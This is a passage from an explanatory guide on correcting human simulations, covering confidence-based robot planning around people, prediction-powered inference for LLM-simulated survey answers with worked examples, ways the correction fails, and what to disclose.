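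Designers can also make a robot more cautious when its model of a person fails. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a small drone that flies around someone walking through a room. Its predictions rest on the assumption that the person is heading directly for a known goal, and β measures confidence in that assumption. The drone keeps weights on about ten values of β and updates them with Bayes' rule. If the person turns aside unexpectedly, weight shifts to the low values, which spread the predictions over many possible paths, and the drone leaves more room. The weights also drift back towards equality, so older observations gradually lose influence.

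Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them in simulations of three drones. One drone adjusted β, its confidence in its model of human movement, while the other two kept β fixed at 0.05 or 10. In one room, people walked around a coffee spill that was missing from the model. The drone that adjusted β almost always kept a safe distance and reached its goal sooner than the other two. When people headed for a goal missing from the model, all three drones kept similar distances, but the one that adjusted β was several seconds faster. The recorded walkers couldn't react to the drones, so the test doesn't show how people and drones respond to each other.

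*Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games* (2025) is more cautious and has the robot plan for the worst human response within a range that the designer sets. Both methods work without identifying the person's bias, because keeping a distance is safe whatever the person is doing. For a health app, the nearest equivalent may be to ask the patient what is wrong instead of sending another message.

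### 5. Correct the results with a small human sample

If real people can face the same decision as the simulated ones, the designer can measure the average error and subtract it. This is prediction-powered inference. Suppose 10,000 simulated people accept an offer 62 percent of the time. The designer also makes the offer to 200 real people and runs a simulation matched to each one. Of the real people, 48 percent accept, compared with 60 percent of their simulated counterparts. The correction is:

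corrected estimate = simulated average for everyone + average of (real − simulated) in the matched sample

This gives 62 + (48 − 60) = 50 percent. The simulations can be biased without biasing the result, because the matched pairs measure the bias. How precise the result is depends on how often the pairs agree:

(standard error)² = variance of simulated answers / 10,000 + variance of (real − simulated) / 200

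If 17 percent of pairs disagree, the difference is 0 for 83 percent of pairs and 1 or −1 for the rest. Its variance is then 0.17 − 0.12², about 0.156, and the standard error is 2.8 percentage points, compared with 3.5 from the 200 real people alone. If 26 percent disagree, the standard error is also 3.5, so adding the simulations does not make the estimate more precise.

A weight w can limit the influence of poor simulations:

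corrected estimate = real average + w × (simulated average for everyone − simulated average in the matched sample)

With w = 1 the estimate is 50 percent again, and with w = 0 it is the 48 percent from real people. The designer picks the w that gives the smallest standard error.

| Pairs that disagree | Standard error with w = 1 | Best w | Standard error with best w | Real people needed for the same precision |
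|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 2.8 points | 0.68 | 2.6 points | 368 |
| 26% | 3.5 points | 0.50 | 3.1 points | 264 |
| 33% | 4.0 points | 0.36 | 3.3 points | 228 |

Current language models give results like the last row, or worse. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) simulated answers to questions about diet, living standards and politics, then corrected them with 100 human answers. The four methods of generating answers had average errors of 35 to 86 percent before correction and 3 to 5 percent afterwards, when the simulations were given the best weight. Giving them full weight made the estimates less precise than the human answers alone. The best weight increased precision, but by no more than adding 14 percent more people would have. The average weights ranged from 0.05 to 0.3, so most of the improvement in accuracy came from the 100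 people.

Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, found even smaller gains across 83 questions from two large US surveys. For estimates of averages, using the best language models had the same effect as adding less than 3 percent more people, or about six extra interviews in a survey of 200. Conventional statistical models trained on earlier rounds of the surveys added 7.5 percent for opinions and 12.2 percent for health. Language models may still be useful for a new question with no earlier answers to learn from, since GPT-5-mini predicted people's ratings of their own health about as well as a conventional model trained on nearly 1,000 answers.

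The designer can't use the same human answers both to train the simulator and to correct it. With 1,000 answers to divide, Krsteski and colleagues got the smallest error by using 20 percent for training and 80 percent for correction.

### When the correction fails

The correction assumes that the human sample represents the target population. Suppose the simulated people have no present bias, and they match patient customers exactly but overstate acceptance by 24 percentage points among impatient ones. If half of all customers are impatient and the true acceptance rate is 50 percent, the simulation overstates it by 12 points and gives 62 percent. But impatient people are less likely to finish a survey. If they make up only 20 percent of the sample, the measured error is 4.8 points and the corrected estimate is 57.2 percent. Recruiting more people in the same way would narrow the margin of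 error but would not bring the estimate closer to the true rate.

The designer can repair this by counting each impatient person's answer four times, which restores the equal split. This requires knowing who was impatient, or having recorded something else that accounts for who replied. Tigre and Souto therefore require a list of everyone invited, including those who didn't respond. In their simulations, the repair failed when willingness to respond depended on the missing answer itself. The method's 95 percent confidence intervals then contained the true value in at most 0.2 percent of runs.

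A correction that works for the whole population can make the estimate for a subgroup worse. When Krsteski and colleagues applied one correction to everyone's estimated calorie intake, the error for men fell from 13.9 to 8.7 percent, but the error for women rose from 4.6 to 7.3 percent. A designer who makes separate decisions for different groups needs enough people in each group to check the correction for that group.

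The correction adjusts an average but doesn't change how the simulated people behave. A developer could use it to adjust an AI agent's success rate with simulated customers, but those customers would still be too polite to train the agent with, a kind of fault the User-Sim Index can show. The correction also can't help with a public policy that nobody has tried, because there are no real responses to compare with the simulated ones. A small pilot can supply them, provided people respond to it as they would to the full policy.

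### Where the guidance disagrees

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) advises psychologists not to use language models as participants, though it accepts them for brainstorming and pilot testing. Hullman and colleagues would allow simulated participants in a study that tests a hypothesis, but only with a statistical correction, because a close match in one setting can't rule out a systematic error in another. They also ask whether a researcher with enough human data to estimate the error still needs the simulations.

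They are less concerned about using uncorrected simulations to choose which ideas to test on people, but this carries some risk too. In one set of four simulated experiments they describe, the models correctly predicted the direction of 10 of 12 effects, and both failures were among the smaller effects. Many effects in social science are small, so a designer who relies on these simulations may discard good ideas and pursue bad ones.

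Tigre and Souto are more permissive and allow uncorrected simulations for a group of customers if human data show a calibration slope between 0.5 and 1.5. The slope is the average rise in real answers when simulated answers rise by one point, so 1 is ideal. Their approval is temporary and covers only one family of questions and one version of the model. But a constant error doesn't affect the slope. If the simulations overstated everyone's interest in a product by the same amount, the slope would still be 1.

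Hullman and colleagues' rule is safer for decisions that are hard to reverse. A designer who has already collected a representative human sample to check the slope can also use it to correct the estimate, at almost no extra expense. An uncorrected ranking may be good enough for choosing which of ten messages to try first, because the trial will reveal a bad choice.

### What to disclose

Someone deciding whether to rely on a proxy needs enough information to repeat these checks. A report on one should include:

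- **The purpose.** Which decision the proxy will inform, and which people it represents.
- **The behavioural model.** The value and source of each bias setting, and what the designer assumed about people's long-run aims. For a language model, *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* recommends recording every prompt, the model version and all settings. Whether the model reasoned before answering belongs here too.
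- **The human data.** How the designer recruited people, how many refused, and which people and settings the designer kept for testing.
- **Failed attempts.** How many prompts or models the designer tried before choosing this one, since the best of 50 may have done well by luck.
- **Sensitivity.** Which rival biases would change the decision, and how much the fitted noise level varied between tasks.
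- **Results before and after correction.** For the offer above, with 17 percent of pairs disagreeing and the best weight, these are 62 percent from simulations, 48 percent from 200 people, and a corrected estimate of 49.4 percent with a standard error of 2.6 points. Errors for each important subgroup should appear beside them.
- **When to test again.** A new model version, a price outside the tested range or a different group of users would each be a reason to repeat the human comparison.
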